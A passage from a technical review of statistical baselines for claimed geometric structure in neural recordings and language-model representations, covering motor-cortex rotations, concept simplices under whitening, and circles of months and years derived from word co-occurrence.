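Stavisky and colleagues attributed T8's result mainly to weaker signals from his older electrodes. He also tended to speak quietly and less clearly. The explanation is plausible, because the word he was saying could be decoded from his neural activity with only 62% accuracy, compared with 84% for T5. T8's result is therefore weak evidence that his motor cortex lacked rotations, but the evidence for rotations still comes from only one person.

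The significant result also does not show what function the rotations serve. People can still speak after damage to this part of the cortex, so its activity is not necessary for speech. Stavisky and colleagues suggested that the area may receive a copy of the speech commands, and that its local circuits may respond with the same kind of pattern they produce during reaching.

### Directions that stay stable for longer than expected

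Surrogates that keep simple features can also test claims about directions in activation space. Kimmel, Elsayed and colleagues (2020), in *Value and choice as separable and stable representations in orbitofrontal cortex*, offered two monkeys between zero and eight drops of juice for holding their gaze still for several seconds. They recorded 68 units in one monkey and 342 in the other. For each moment, they used regression to find the directions in activity space that best represented the offer size, the monkey's choice and the expected reward.

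Some of these directions hardly changed for seconds at a time. Any direction computed from smooth, low-dimensional activity will change slowly, so this stability may not mean that another brain area could read out the information with fixed connections. Kimmel and colleagues therefore made synthetic data with the same smoothness and dimensionality but no information about the task, and measured how much the directions turned.

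For about half a second while the offer was visible, the direction for offer size was more stable than in the synthetic data. A different direction then represented offer size for about three seconds. The direction for choice was stable from about 1.5 seconds after the offer until the end of the trial. The result for expected reward held in one monkey but was unclear in the other.

Kimmel and colleagues also tested whether each direction explained more variance than a random one. A direction drawn uniformly from a 342-dimensional space explains on average only 0.3% of the variance, so almost any direction fitted to the data would explain more. They instead drew random directions that reflected the data's dimensionality, which gave larger, more conservative p-values.

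Noise alone can make two estimates of the same direction look different, so to test the claim that two variables have separate representations, Kimmel and colleagues used identical directions with added noise as their null model. This reverses the usual test of whether two directions are more similar than chance. They found that the real pairs were less similar than this noise could explain.

### A rotation without recurrent connections

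Kalidindi, Cross and colleagues (2021), in *Rotational dynamics in motor cortex are consistent with a feedback controller*, asked whether a rotation that passes the TME test must come from connections within the motor cortex. Many researchers had attributed the rotations to a pattern generator, a circuit that produces muscle commands largely by itself. Others treat the motor cortex as a feedback controller, which continually adjusts its commands using information from the limb.

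Kalidindi and colleagues trained artificial networks to control a simulated arm with two joints and six muscles. Each network had two layers of 500 units and received the joint angles, joint velocities and muscle activity with a 50-millisecond delay. In a posture task, a sudden force pushed the arm about 3 centimetres away, and the network had to bring it back. In a reaching task, the network moved the hand to one of 32 targets.

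They then trained more networks, this time without recurrent connections or the terms that let a unit retain some of its previous activity. The units' activity could therefore change over time only because their inputs did.

The table shows how well a purely rotational rule and a linear rule of any kind fit the data, each tested against TME surrogates. It also includes recordings from monkeys performing a similar posture task, with 553 neurons from the motor cortex and 219 from somatosensory and parietal areas, which process information about the body.

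| Activity | R², rotation only | p-value | R², any linear rule | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network, posture | 0.55 | 0.001 | 0.83 | below 0.001 |
| Network without recurrence, posture | 0.43 | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.3 |
| Recurrent network, reaching | 0.70 | below 0.001 | 0.83 | below 0.001 |
| Network without recurrence, reaching | 0.46 | 0.01 | 0.56 | 0.15 |
| Monkey motor cortex, posture | 0.41 | below 0.001 | 0.50 | below 0.001 |
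| Monkey somatosensory and parietal cortex, posture | 0.49 | below 0.001 | 0.56 | below 0.001 |

Rotations were significant even in the networks without recurrence, so a significant rotation does not show that recurrent connections produced it. These networks did not exceed the surrogates when the statistic was the fit of any linear rule. That result does not make the statistic a reliable sign of recurrence, because it comes from networks trained for two tasks, and a p-value of 0.15 or 0.3 is not evidence that an effect is absent.

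The rotations in the networks without recurrence came from the arm. When an arm moves, its velocity changes first and its position follows, so plotting one against the other gives a loop. As with the velocity-tuned neurons, the loops for opposite movements turn the same way. Kalidindi and colleagues found such rotations in the joint angles and velocities of both the simulated arm and the monkeys, but not in muscle activity. Even in the recurrent networks, a weighted sum of the feedback signals reproduced the activity in the jPCA planes almost perfectly (R² = 0.99).

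The monkeys' somatosensory cortex also showed significant rotations during reaching, which fits the idea that the pattern runs through the whole loop of brain, muscles, limb and senses. The finding does not show that feedback causes the rotations in the motor cortex, and Kalidindi and colleagues wrote that they could not directly refute the idea of a pattern generator. Their model also failed to capture the complex activity that starts 100 to 150 milliseconds before a movement. Feedback from the movement cannot explain that activity, because the limb has not yet moved.

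In the posture task, the median surrogate for the recurrent network's output layer reached an R² of 0.27 for rotation and 0.49 for any linear rule, so smoothness, correlations and tuning accounted for about half of the apparent rotation. In the input layer, the real data gave 0.51 for rotation and 0.88 for any linear rule, and the surrogate medians were 0.29 and 0.48. The ratio of the rotational fit to the linear fit was therefore 0.58 for the real data and 0.60 for the surrogates. This ratio, which Churchland and colleagues used, would have shown no difference, although both fits were significantly better in the real data.

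A very weak rotation can also give a significant result. Kalidindi and colleagues trained networks to follow a target moving at constant speed, which disrupts the usual relation between position and velocity. The rotational rule then explained only 13% of the variation (R² = 0.13), and the fastest rotation, at 0.18 cycles per second, completed less than a third of a turn during the trial. The R² was still higher than in the TME surrogates. T8's speech data had a slightly higher R² of 0.15, but it did not exceed the surrogates' values. The surrogates take their covariances from each dataset, so the same R² can be significant in one dataset and not in another. Papers that report a p-value from this test should therefore also report the R² and the range of values from the surrogates.

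Kalidindi and colleagues also found TME unreliable with fewer than 30 signals. When they sampled only as many neurons as there were muscle or joint signals, neural rotations were no longer significant. They therefore compared the muscle and joint signals with 1,000 equally small random samples of neurons instead of using TME. In all but one of the monkeys tested, a rotation fitted the muscle signals significantly worse than the neural signals, so the small number of muscles could not by itself explain their lack of rotation.

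## Simplices and right angles among concepts, and the same shapes among random words

Tensor maximum entropy makes surrogates that keep the covariances of the data, whereas Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, removed the covariances before they looked for shapes. They reported that language models represent a category such as {mammal, bird, fish} as a simplex, and that the step from a general concept to a more specific one is at a right angle to the general concept. Critics then found similar shapes among random words.

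### From a list of words to a concept vector

A language model has one output vector γ(y), called an unembedding, for each token y in its vocabulary. To predict the token that follows a text x, the model computes the dot product of λ(x), the residual stream vector after the last layer, with every unembedding. The probability of token y is proportional to exp(λ(x)·γ(y)). Gemma-2B, the small Google model in the main experiments, has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, and its vectors have 2,048 dimensions.

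The model's predictions do not determine the angles between unembeddings. Multiplying every γ(y) by an invertible matrix A, and every λ(x) by the inverse transpose of A, changes those angles but leaves every prediction the same. Anyone who measures angles therefore has to choose A. Park and colleagues chose whitening:

g(y) = Cov(γ)^(−½) (γ(y) − mean of γ)

The whitened vocabulary has mean zero, variance 1 in every direction and no correlations. In earlier work, the same researchers argued for a linear transformation A that makes concepts perpendicular if they can vary independently, such as the language of a text and the sex of the person it describes. They use whitening to estimate A.

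The concepts came from WordNet, a database that arranges English words from general to specific. The list for "mammal" contains all the words below "mammal" in the hierarchy, along with their plurals and capitalised forms. Keeping only lists with at least 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary left 593 noun concepts and 364 verb concepts. The method needs single-token words, so it cannot place "Babe Ruth" under "baseball player", as *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) points out.

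To turn a list into a vector, Park and colleagues used a form of linear discriminant analysis. If m is the mean of g(y) over the list and S is the covariance within it, the concept vector is

ℓ = (u·m)u, where u = S⁻¹m/|S⁻¹m|

The factor S⁻¹ gives more weight to directions in which the listed words vary little. Most lists have far fewer words than the space has dimensions, so S⁻¹ is a pseudo-inverse of a regularised estimate. The vector ℓ is scaled so that the projection g(y)·ℓ/|ℓ|² averages 1 over the listed words.

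### Why the theory predicts right angles and simplices

Park and colleagues required that adding the vector for "animal" to λ(x) should make animal words more likely without changing the relative probability of any two of them. Every animal word must then have the same dot product with ℓ_animal, so "cat" is exactly as much an animal as "dog". The contrast between mammals and other animals involves only animal words, so its direction must be perpendicular to ℓ_animal:

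ℓ_animal · (ℓ_mammal − ℓ_animal) = 0

The argument for simplices is similar. If the vectors for mammal, bird and fish lay on one line, no step along the line could make "fish" more likely without changing the ratio of "mammal" to "bird". A model that can assign any set of probabilities to k mutually exclusive categories therefore needs k vectors that form the corners of a simplex.

In Gemma-2B, the cosine between a parent concept's vector and the difference "child minus parent" was close to 0 across the noun and verb hierarchies. Results were largely the same for nouns in LLaMA-3-8B, a larger model from Meta. In plots of Gemma's vocabulary, words for mammals, birds and fish lay near the three corners of a triangle.

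### Nonsense categories

*The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, a LessWrong post, reports running the paper's code on new word lists. Some lists contained words for emotions such as joy, sadness and anger, and five others each contained about 100 unrelated words, such as "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly". The nonsense categories also formed a simplex and appeared orthogonal. Joy and sadness looked orthogonal too, although the post argued that opposites should point in opposite directions. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the orthogonality and simplex results are "trivially true in high-dimensional spaces".

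The nonsense words were not entirely random, because ChatGPT had chosen them and most of them name physical objects. One commenter repeated the test with tokens drawn at random from Gemma's vocabulary. Simplices appeared again, but their corners were closer to the centre than those of the animal categories.

The simplices follow from the definition. Three points form a triangle unless they lie on a line, and four form a tetrahedron unless they lie in a plane. In general, the convex hull of k points, the smallest convex shape containing them, is a simplex unless they fit in a flat space of fewer than k − 1 dimensions. In 2,048 dimensions, up to 2,049 random points almost never fit in such a space.

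The prediction that words gather near the corners is stronger, but it can also hold for random words. Suppose m is the mean of N unrelated whitened vectors in d dimensions. Each vector contributes 1/N of itself to m, so its dot product with m averages d/N. The squared length of m is also about d/N, so the projections of the N words onto m, in units of m's length, average 1. The projections of all other words average 0, and both groups have a standard deviation of about √(N/d). For 100 words in 2,048 dimensions, the standard deviation is about 0.22, so the two groups hardly overlap. Park and colleagues' plots used the same words to estimate the corners and to show the clusters.

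The same problem affects their intervention test. Adding the "plant to animal" vector, scaled to length 1, to λ(x) raised the log-odds of an animal word against a plant word by 5.1 on average, but changed the log-odds of a reptile word against a mammal word by only −0.06. The change always equals the dot product of the added vector with g(y₁) − g(y₀), whatever the text, so the test measures the same geometry. With plain means, two nonsense lists of 100 words each should give a change of √(2d/N), or about 6.4, between the lists and about 0 within a list. The 6.4 is not directly comparable to the 5.1, because the real lists differ in size and the estimator is not a plain mean. But without held-out words or a shuffled baseline, a change of 5.1 is hard to interpret.

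### Random directions and exact fits in many dimensions

The squared coordinates of a random unit vector in d dimensions sum to 1, so each one averages 1/d. If the first axis points along a fixed direction, the vector's first coordinate is its cosine with that direction. The cosine therefore averages 0 and has a standard deviation of 1/√d. In 4,096 dimensions, the standard deviation is 1/64, or about 0.016. Only about one in 16,000 pairs of random vectors is more than 3.6 degrees from a right angle.

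High dimension also makes linear fits too easy. Write n points as the rows of a matrix H and add a column of ones. If the points are in general position and have at least n − 1 dimensions, the n rows of the enlarged matrix are linearly independent. The equation

[H 1]W = F

then has an exact solution W for any target coordinates F. In other words, an affine map (a linear map plus a shift) can take the points to a circle, a helix or a random scatter with no error at all.

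Hong, Ma and Zhao (2026), in *Manifold Pretraining Engineering*, encountered this problem when they tried to improve a language model's arithmetic by training it to place numbers on a helix. Their first training signal measured how closely a linear map could fit the model's vectors for the numbers 10 to 99 to points on a helix. Because there were only 90 vectors in 4,096 dimensions, a linear map could fit them to any target, even a helix with the numbers in shuffled order. Accuracy on new addition problems was 13.8% without this signal and 13.8 to 15.7% with it, whichever target they used.

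They then switched to centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the dot products between all pairs of items in the model with those in the target. Shifting, rotating or uniformly rescaling the points does not change the score, but stretching them into another shape does. With the same fine-tuning method, the correct helix now raised accuracy from 14% to 29%. Accuracy with the shuffled helix was only 7 to 11% across three methods.

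A fit that beats shuffled labels may still not identify a shape. Hong and colleagues tested how well linear maps could recover target coordinates for many kinds of concepts in eight language models. In 27 of 34 domains, the fit clearly exceeded a permutation null in every model, but targets of the wrong shape were often almost as easy to recover. Beating the null shows that the vectors contain information about how the items are related. To support a particular shape, the fit also has to beat plausible alternatives, such as a line when the proposed shape is a circle.

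### What whitening forces

A commenter on the LessWrong post suspected that whitening made most of the results trivial and expected random unembeddings to give mostly the same results. Whether the commenter is right depends on how many vectors the analyst whitens.

With n vectors in general position and at least n − 1 dimensions, whitening always produces a regular simplex. The centred data matrix has the singular value decomposition UΣVᵀ, where Σ contains the spread along each direction. Whitening makes all the nonzero entries of Σ equal, which turns the matrix of dot products into

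(n − 1)(I − J/n)

where I is the identity matrix and every entry of J is 1. Every pair of vectors then has the same distance and a cosine of −1/(n − 1). For 100 vectors, that is −0.01, whatever they were before.

Gemma has many more tokens than dimensions, so whitening cannot make all its tokens equidistant, but it does determine how similar they are on average. The average squared dot product over all pairs of tokens and the average squared length both become d, so a typical cosine is about √d/d = 1/√d, or 0.022, the same as for random directions. No other linear transformation with the same total variance gives a smaller average squared dot product.

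Whitening makes typical unrelated words nearly perpendicular, but related words such as "dog" and "cat" can still be similar, because pairs of animal words make up a tiny share of all pairs. The commenter's suspicion is therefore mostly right about random categories but does not cover everything Park and colleagues found. They also reported that the right angles in the hierarchy disappeared when they centred the unembeddings without whitening them, so that result depends on the choice of A.

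### The shuffled baselines

Kiho Park agreed in a reply to the post that the original experiments lacked sufficient baselines. The revised paper added a baseline that shuffles the unembeddings among the tokens. Each concept keeps the size of its list and its overlaps with other lists, but its vectors now belong to random words. The table gives the results for nouns in Gemma-2B.

| Measurement | Real unembeddings | Shuffled unembeddings |
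|---|---|---|
| Projection of held-out words onto their concept's vector | near 1 | near 0 |
| Cosine between sibling concepts, such as mammal and bird | substantial | near 0 |
| Cosine between parent and "child minus parent", full lists | near 0 | near 0 |
| The same cosine, separate 70% samples of each list | near 0 | about −0.2 |

With full lists, the right angle appears in both columns because the child's list is part of the parent's. Park and colleagues explained this using plain means of random vectors. If the parent has N words, the dot product of the child's mean with the parent's mean is d/N. The squared length of the parent's mean is also d/N, so the difference between the two means is at right angles to the parent's mean. The shared words also make the two means similar. If the child has a quarter of the parent's words, the cosine between their means is 0.5, even when the lists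 are meaningless.

To break this inclusion, Park and colleagues estimated each vector from a separate random 70% of its list. The cosines stayed near 0 for the real concepts but not for the shuffled ones, and Park and colleagues concluded that the right angles reflect meaning. The arithmetic supports a narrower conclusion. For shuffled concepts, sampling leaves the dot product of the two means at d/N on average but raises the squared length of the parent's mean to d/(0.7N). If the child has 40% of the parent's words, the expected cosine is −0.21. Shuffled concepts fail the test because a different sample of random words gives a noticeably different parent vector, while real concepts pass if their words have enough in common to give nearly the same vector each time.

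Once the vectors are stable, right angles are expected. If the children divide the parent's words among themselves, the parent's mean is the weighted average of the children's means. The weighted differences "child minus parent" then add up to zero, and so do their dot products with the parent. A single child could still deviate from a right angle, but in 2,048 dimensions, a difference in a random direction is almost always nearly perpendicular to the parent. A stricter null would keep the shared component of each concept and give its children random offsets. The measured angles might be no closer to 90 degrees than the angles under that null.

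Another baseline replaced the real parent with a random concept. The cosine was then far from 0, which Park and colleagues took as evidence that high dimension did not cause the right angles. But subtracting an unrelated vector is enough to produce a cosine far from 0. If a and b are perpendicular and equally long, the cosine between b and a − b is −0.71. This baseline therefore shows that a child's vector contains a component along its real parent, but does not rule out an effect of high dimension.

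The first two results in the table are the strongest. Words from the same concept share a direction that also fits new words from that concept, and related concepts have similar vectors. The shuffle exaggerates the first result because it separates the forms of each word. In the real data, "dog" may be used for the estimate while "Dogs" is held out. If every word had four forms with identical vectors, plain means of a nonsense category would give held-out projections of about 0.68 instead of 0. Values near 1 would still exceed this, but a fairer shuffle would keep all forms of a word together. Shared word forms are less likely to explain the similarity between sibling concepts, because their lists mostly contain different words.

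Park also answered the example of joy and sadness. The critics' plot did not use an estimated vector for joy, so it could not show the angle between the vectors for joy and sadness. Using the critics' word lists, Park found a cosine of 0.22, about ten times the standard deviation for random directions, so the two concepts are neither unrelated nor opposite. According to one of the critics, Park and colleagues expected no negative correlation, because some contexts make both "sad" and "joy" more likely. The critics accepted that the new shuffling controls were much better but still worried about steering, in which researchers add a vector to a model's activations to change its output. If joy and sadness are not opposites, subtracting the vector for sadness may not make a text more joyful.

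After the revision, Choe, Veitch and colleagues (2025) presented the claims about simplices and right angles again in a conference talk with the same title as the paper. Ma and Wolfinger (2026), in *Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models*, cited Golechha and colleagues as showing that both structures arise trivially, even for random sets of concepts. That is true of the simplices and of right angles computed from full lists, but it does not explain the results on held-out words or the similarity between siblings.

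### A hierarchy from word co-occurrence

*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) offers an explanation for the structure that random words lack. Nava and Wyart found that words close together in WordNet's hierarchy occur near each other in text more often than their individual frequencies predict. This excess falls roughly exponentially with the number of steps between the two words in the hierarchy. Word2vec, an older method that gives each word one vector, learns from such co-occurrences, so the dot products between its vectors should fall with distance in the same way.

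Similarity that depends only on distance gives wave-shaped components in smooth signals, where distance is measured along a line, and components that separate branches on a symmetric tree. Swapping the two branches below any word in the tree leaves all the distances unchanged, so the matrix of dot products has eigenvectors that are positive on one branch and negative on the other.

A small example tree has "organism" at the top, "plant" and "animal" below it, and "flower", "tree", "bird" and "fish" at the bottom. The first eigenvector has the same sign for all seven words. The second separates the plant branch from the animal branch, and the next two separate flowers from trees and birds from fish. With the decay rate that Nava and Wyart fitted, the second eigenvalue is about 2.7 and the next two are about 1.8 each. Nava and Wyart proved that the broadest splits come first whenever the similarity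 is positive and falls with distance.

They found this order in word2vec vectors and also in Gemma-2B's unembeddings. The hierarchy in Gemma may therefore be an expected by-product of how often pairs of words occur together, with no mechanism specific to hierarchies, though Gemma could still use it to predict words. Their theory also predicts only approximate right angles, whereas Park and colleagues' theory predicts exact ones.

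## Circles of months and curves of years in language models

Word co-occurrence can also explain why language models arrange words for time in regular shapes. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) reported that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B place the days of the week and the months of the year in order around circles. They then intervened on such circles to test whether models use them.

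The researchers found the circles with sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. They expected an autoencoder to represent a circle with many similar directions, so they grouped similar ones and plotted what each group contributed to the activations. Among 1,000 groups in GPT-2, one showed the weekdays in a circle, another the months and a third the years of the twentieth century.

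### Moving a weekday around its circle

Engels and colleagues tested three language models on 49 prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and 144 such as "Four months from January is". Mistral 7B answered 31 and 125 correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 also has the circles but answered only 8 and 10 correctly, about what guessing would give (7 and 12), so having a circle is not enough to do the arithmetic.

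The intervention on the two larger models had four steps:

1. Record the activations at the token for the starting day and keep the first five principal components.
2. Fit a linear map, called a circular probe, that sends day α to the point (cos 2πα/7, sin 2πα/7).
3. Run the model on a prompt, but move the activation to another day's point on the circle. Set everything outside the circle's plane to its average over all prompts.
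4. Measure whether the model now prefers the answer that fits the new day.

In early layers, this changed the answers almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the new day. The effect faded around layers 15 to 17, where the model copies the day to the last token. Engels and colleagues also used the plane that the sparse autoencoder had found, instead of one fitted to the task's principal components. At layer 8 of Mistral, the old answer's score then averaged 2.01 below the new answer's, compared with 2.58 below for the fitted plane.

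These results show that the plane carries the identity of the starting day to later layers, but they are weaker evidence for the circular order. If the five components distinguish only the seven days, a linear map from them to a circle with the days in random order still explains 5/6 of the variance on average. For twelve months, the average is 5/11. The experiment's three baselines did not include a circle with the days in shuffled order, which would have tested whether the order matters.

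### From word counts to a circle of months

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derived the circles from statistics of text. Let P_ij be the probability that words i and j occur near each other, and P_i and P_j their individual frequencies. The normalised co-occurrence is

M_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / (½(P_ij + P_i P_j))

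Each entry of M is positive if its two words occur together more often than chance predicts and negative if less often. Earlier work showed that word2vec approximately learns the leading eigenvectors of M, each scaled by the square root of its eigenvalue's size. If M has no negative eigenvalues and the word vectors have enough dimensions, their dot products reproduce M.

Karkada and colleagues then assumed that M_ij depends only on the time between the dates that the two words name. January and February, for example, should co-occur as strongly as June and July. This makes the matrix for the twelve months circulant, so its eigenvectors are sines and cosines. For a month at angle θ around the year, the embedding is

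(a₁ cos θ, a₁ sin θ, a₂ cos 2θ, a₂ sin 2θ, …)

The first two coordinates trace a circle. The third is proportional to cos 2θ = cos²θ − sin²θ, which bends the circle into the outline of a saddle. A plot of the first two coordinates does not show this bend.

The amplitudes a_n come from the text. In English Wikipedia, co-occurrence between months falls roughly exponentially with the time between them. If x runs from −1 to 1 over the year and σ is the decay length, the theory gives, for many evenly spaced dates,

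a_n² ∝ 1/(1 + σ²π²n²)

When the decay is slow, the second wave has about half the amplitude of the first.

### The open curve of years

Years do not wrap around. Let x now run from −1 for the first year to 1 for the last, and let co-occurrence be proportional to exp(−d/σ) for two years a distance d apart. The principal components then alternate between sines and cosines of k_n x, each with its mean removed. Their frequencies solve

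k_n = (n + 1)π/2 − arctan(σk_n), for odd n

k_n = nπ/2 + arctan(k_n/(1 + σ(1 + σ)k_n²)), for even n

and their amplitudes follow from

a_n² = 2σ/(1 + σ²k_n²)

The first two equations have k_n on both sides, so they need a numerical solution. When σ = 2, the decay length equals the whole period, and the first three components have frequencies of 1.84, 3.19 and 4.82 and explain 52%, 18% and 8% of the variance. Plotting any two of these components against each other gives a Lissajous curve.

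Apart from the scale of x, the first two are the same sine and cosine that Diaconis and colleagues derived for the horseshoe of politicians. As σ grows further, the curve approaches the parabola of a random walk.

### How well the predictions match

Karkada and colleagues estimated σ from Wikipedia and compared the predicted curves with word embeddings from the same text and with activations of Google's Gemma 2 2B. They took no parameters from Gemma's activations, so the agreement is more persuasive than it would be if the curves had been fitted to those activations. The theory correctly predicted the frequencies and relative amplitudes for word embeddings but usually not their absolute scale, partly because the real matrix M has many negative eigenvalues, which the simplest version of the theory excludes.

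The deviations also have recognisable causes. The curve of years has kinks at the two world wars, since Wikipedia discusses those years unusually often. "May" lies off the circle of months because it is also a verb, but in Gemma it moves towards its place on the circle if the prompt makes clear that it means the month.

When Karkada and colleagues set the co-occurrence of every pair of months to the chance level, the months still lay around a circle in the right order in 1,000-dimensional embeddings. Words such as "ski" and "beach" also vary with the season, and their co-occurrence with each month is enough to recover the order. Ten strongly seasonal words were sufficient, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

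The theory also explains why a linear probe, a regression from activations to a number, can recover the year. The probe approximates a straight line by adding waves, and its squared error falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of components. Karkada and colleagues tested this with the years 1900 to 2020, using 60 years to train each probe and 60 to test it. The error on the training years fell as predicted, but the error on the test years peaked when the probe had about 60 components, enough to fit the training years exactly.

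A good linear fit is therefore weak evidence that the model has a special timeline. In the example with σ = 2, the first component alone, a sine, accounts for 97% of the variance in the dates.

### Chords and stars

*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extended the argument to other symmetries. If a set of transformations maps words onto one another without changing their co-occurrence, the theory predicts the waves that suit those transformations. For rotations of a sphere, these are spherical harmonics, the spherical equivalent of sines and cosines on a ring.

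In a sample of 17 million words from Wikipedia, the time between two months accounted for 87% of the variation in their co-occurrence. The predicted and actual month embeddings had an average cosine of 0.96, compared with 0.35 when the labels were shuffled.

The second test used 371 chorales by Bach. If changing key, or exchanging major and minor by musical inversion, leaves chord co-occurrence unchanged, the 24 major and minor triads should form two interleaved circles. The symmetry accounted for 82% of the variation in co-occurrence, and none of 2,000 random relabellings of the chords came close to that figure (p = 0.0005). The predicted circles matched the embeddings with an average cosine of 0.98 and reproduced the circle of fifths, a standard diagram of related keys. Random relabelling is a weak test because it destroys all musical relations between chords. Predicting chorales left out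 of the fit is more informative, and there the symmetry, with 19 free numbers, did at least about as well as the raw co-occurrence matrix, which has 300.

For the third test, Storan and colleagues reanalysed activations for 188 stars and constellations in Mistral Large 2. Other researchers had described these activations as a sphere. Storan and colleagues found the sphere, with an average cosine of 0.92 to the true positions against 0.12 for shuffled objects, and also the higher harmonics that their theory predicts. Embeddings from four astronomy books showed a weaker sphere (0.55 against 0.22). Selection partly explains that agreement, because they had chosen the four from 24 books whose co-occurrence statistics they tested for correlation with true position. Their theorems, like those of Karkada and colleagues, apply to word embeddings, and only experiments support extending them to language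 models.

### What distance along a curve means

Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, had earlier approached these shapes without word counts. They studied concept manifolds, curves or surfaces in activation space along which the values of one concept lie. They assumed that each value of the concept has its own direction, and that the cosine between two nearby directions is a smooth function g of the squared distance d² between the values. For two vectors u and v of length 1, this gives

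|u − v|² = 2 − 2g(d²) ≈ −2g′(0)d²

Every small step in the concept therefore has a proportional length in activation space. These lengths add up, so distance along the curve is proportional to distance in the concept.

In GPT-2, the years of the twentieth century lay along a curve almost in order, with a rank correlation above 0.99. Recent years were further apart than earlier ones. Distances fitted a logarithmic scale, log(2019 − year), with a correlation of 0.99. GPT-2 came out in 2019, so the scale depends on how long before the model's release a year was. Modell and colleagues chose this scale after an evenly spaced one failed to fit, so it needs a test on another model. If it holds, GPT-2 violates the assumption of Karkada and colleagues that only the interval between two years matters.

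The two accounts also differ on the distance between neighbouring values. With exponentially decaying co-occurrence, the squared distance between nearby dates is proportional to the time between them, as in a random walk. Modell and colleagues assume that the distance itself is proportional to the time. Both can hold if the analyst keeps only a few principal components, because the curve is then a sum of a few smooth waves. Modell and colleagues did usually have to reduce the number of dimensions before the distances matched.

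### Are the curves artefacts?

The model learned the similarities between the vectors from text. They exist in the full space and put the months in the right order. Storan and colleagues showed that shuffling the labels destroys this match. The evidence therefore supports the claim that the model's activations contain the order of the months. A sceptic could still call the circles and curves artefacts, because PCA turns any data with this kind of covariance into waves, but PCA does not create the similarities themselves.

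The curves are also an expected by-product of smooth statistics. An Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process, a random walk pulled back towards a centre, has correlations with the same exponential decay once it settles. A researcher can therefore use such a process in thousands of dimensions, with one step per year, as a null model for the years. If the surrogates have the same decay length as the real years, PCA gives them the Lissajous curves that the theory predicts for the real years. The surrogates contain no historical information except the order of the years, and no network computes with them, so a claim that the model uses the curve to calculate needs other evidence.

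### Word counts as a baseline

To claim that a language model has learned more than this, researchers need to compare its activations with embeddings built from co-occurrence counts. They can count how often the same words occur together in a large text, compute M and its leading eigenvectors, and apply the same test statistic to the embeddings and the activations. A single set of embeddings gives a baseline score that the model's score must exceed, but it doesn't give a p-value as a set of random surrogates would.

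Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, applied this kind of baseline to Gurnee and Tegmark's well-known result that linear probes on Llama-2 can recover the locations of places and the years in which historical figures died. Barenholtz ran the same regressions on static embeddings, which give each word or Wikipedia entry one fixed vector based on the words and links around it. The table shows the share of variance the probes explained (R²) for places and people left out of the fit.

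| Vectors | Latitude | Longitude | Year of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, average over the words in a name | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, one vector per entry | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.82 |

The Wikipedia vectors have an advantage because the researcher supplies the right entry for each name, while a language model has to work out who or what the name refers to. Even so, they show that fixed associations can support most of the decoding. Llama-2 was clearly better at locating places, with a median error of 758 kilometres, compared with 2,448 for the Wikipedia vectors.

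A high R² is also weak evidence of a detailed map or timeline. In a slightly larger set of the same data, a predictor given only a place's true country reached an R² of 0.96 for latitude, and one given only a person's century reached almost exactly 1. No set of vectors ordered people well within a century. Barenholtz recommends static embeddings as a standard comparison for decoding results, but notes that they cannot test causal claims, which require interventions.

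### Patching along the curves

In 2026, overlapping teams at the AI company Goodfire tested such causal claims in Llama-3.1-8B with activation patching, which replaces part of a model's activation during a run and measures how the output changes.

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) studied concepts such as age, temperature, colour and year at layer 19. They divided each concept's values into 5 to 10 bins and averaged the activations of the examples in each bin to get its centroid. They then moved one prompt's activation in small steps along straight lines from each centroid to the next. For a prompt about the temperature outside, the probabilities of words from "freezing" to "burning" changed smoothly, and Bhalla and colleagues concluded that the curves are "not merely geometric artifacts".

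The test shows that these activations influence the output. But small steps along any path usually change a network's output only slightly. This path visits the centroids in order, so the matching words should become likely in the same order. A path through the same centroids in shuffled order would show how much of the smoothness depends on the curve.

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) compared moving along a curve through a model's activations with moving in a straight line. At layer 28, they fitted a smooth curve through the activation centroids for each possible answer to questions about weekdays, months, letters or ages, and they fitted a second curve to the model's output probabilities. Moving along the activation curve from Monday to Thursday made Tuesday and then Wednesday likely on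 the way. Moving in a straight line made the probability jump between days that are not neighbours, and sometimes made unrelated words more likely than any day.

Distances along the two curves also agreed closely. The table gives the correlation between them, and the correlation when distances between activations are measured in a straight line instead of along the curve.

| Concept | Along the activation curve | Straight line |
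|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

The correlations for letters and ages are high partly because distance along an open curve accumulates with each step. Distances along two unrelated curves through the same sequence would also correlate strongly if their steps were fairly even. The straight line is also a weak baseline because it misses the centroids in between. Using straight segments from each centroid to the next, as in the experiment by Bhalla and colleagues, would test whether the curvature itself matters.

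A reverse test is more informative. Wurgaft and colleagues searched for activations that would make the output follow its natural curve, and the resulting path followed the bends of the activation curve. This links the curve to the model's answers. But layer 28 is close to the output of a 32-layer model, so the experiment provides little evidence about how the model computed the answer.

### Calendar sums without a calendar circle

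Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, looked for the calculation itself in the same model. They found that Llama answers "what month is six months after August?" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converting 14 to February, rather than by moving halfway around the circle of months.

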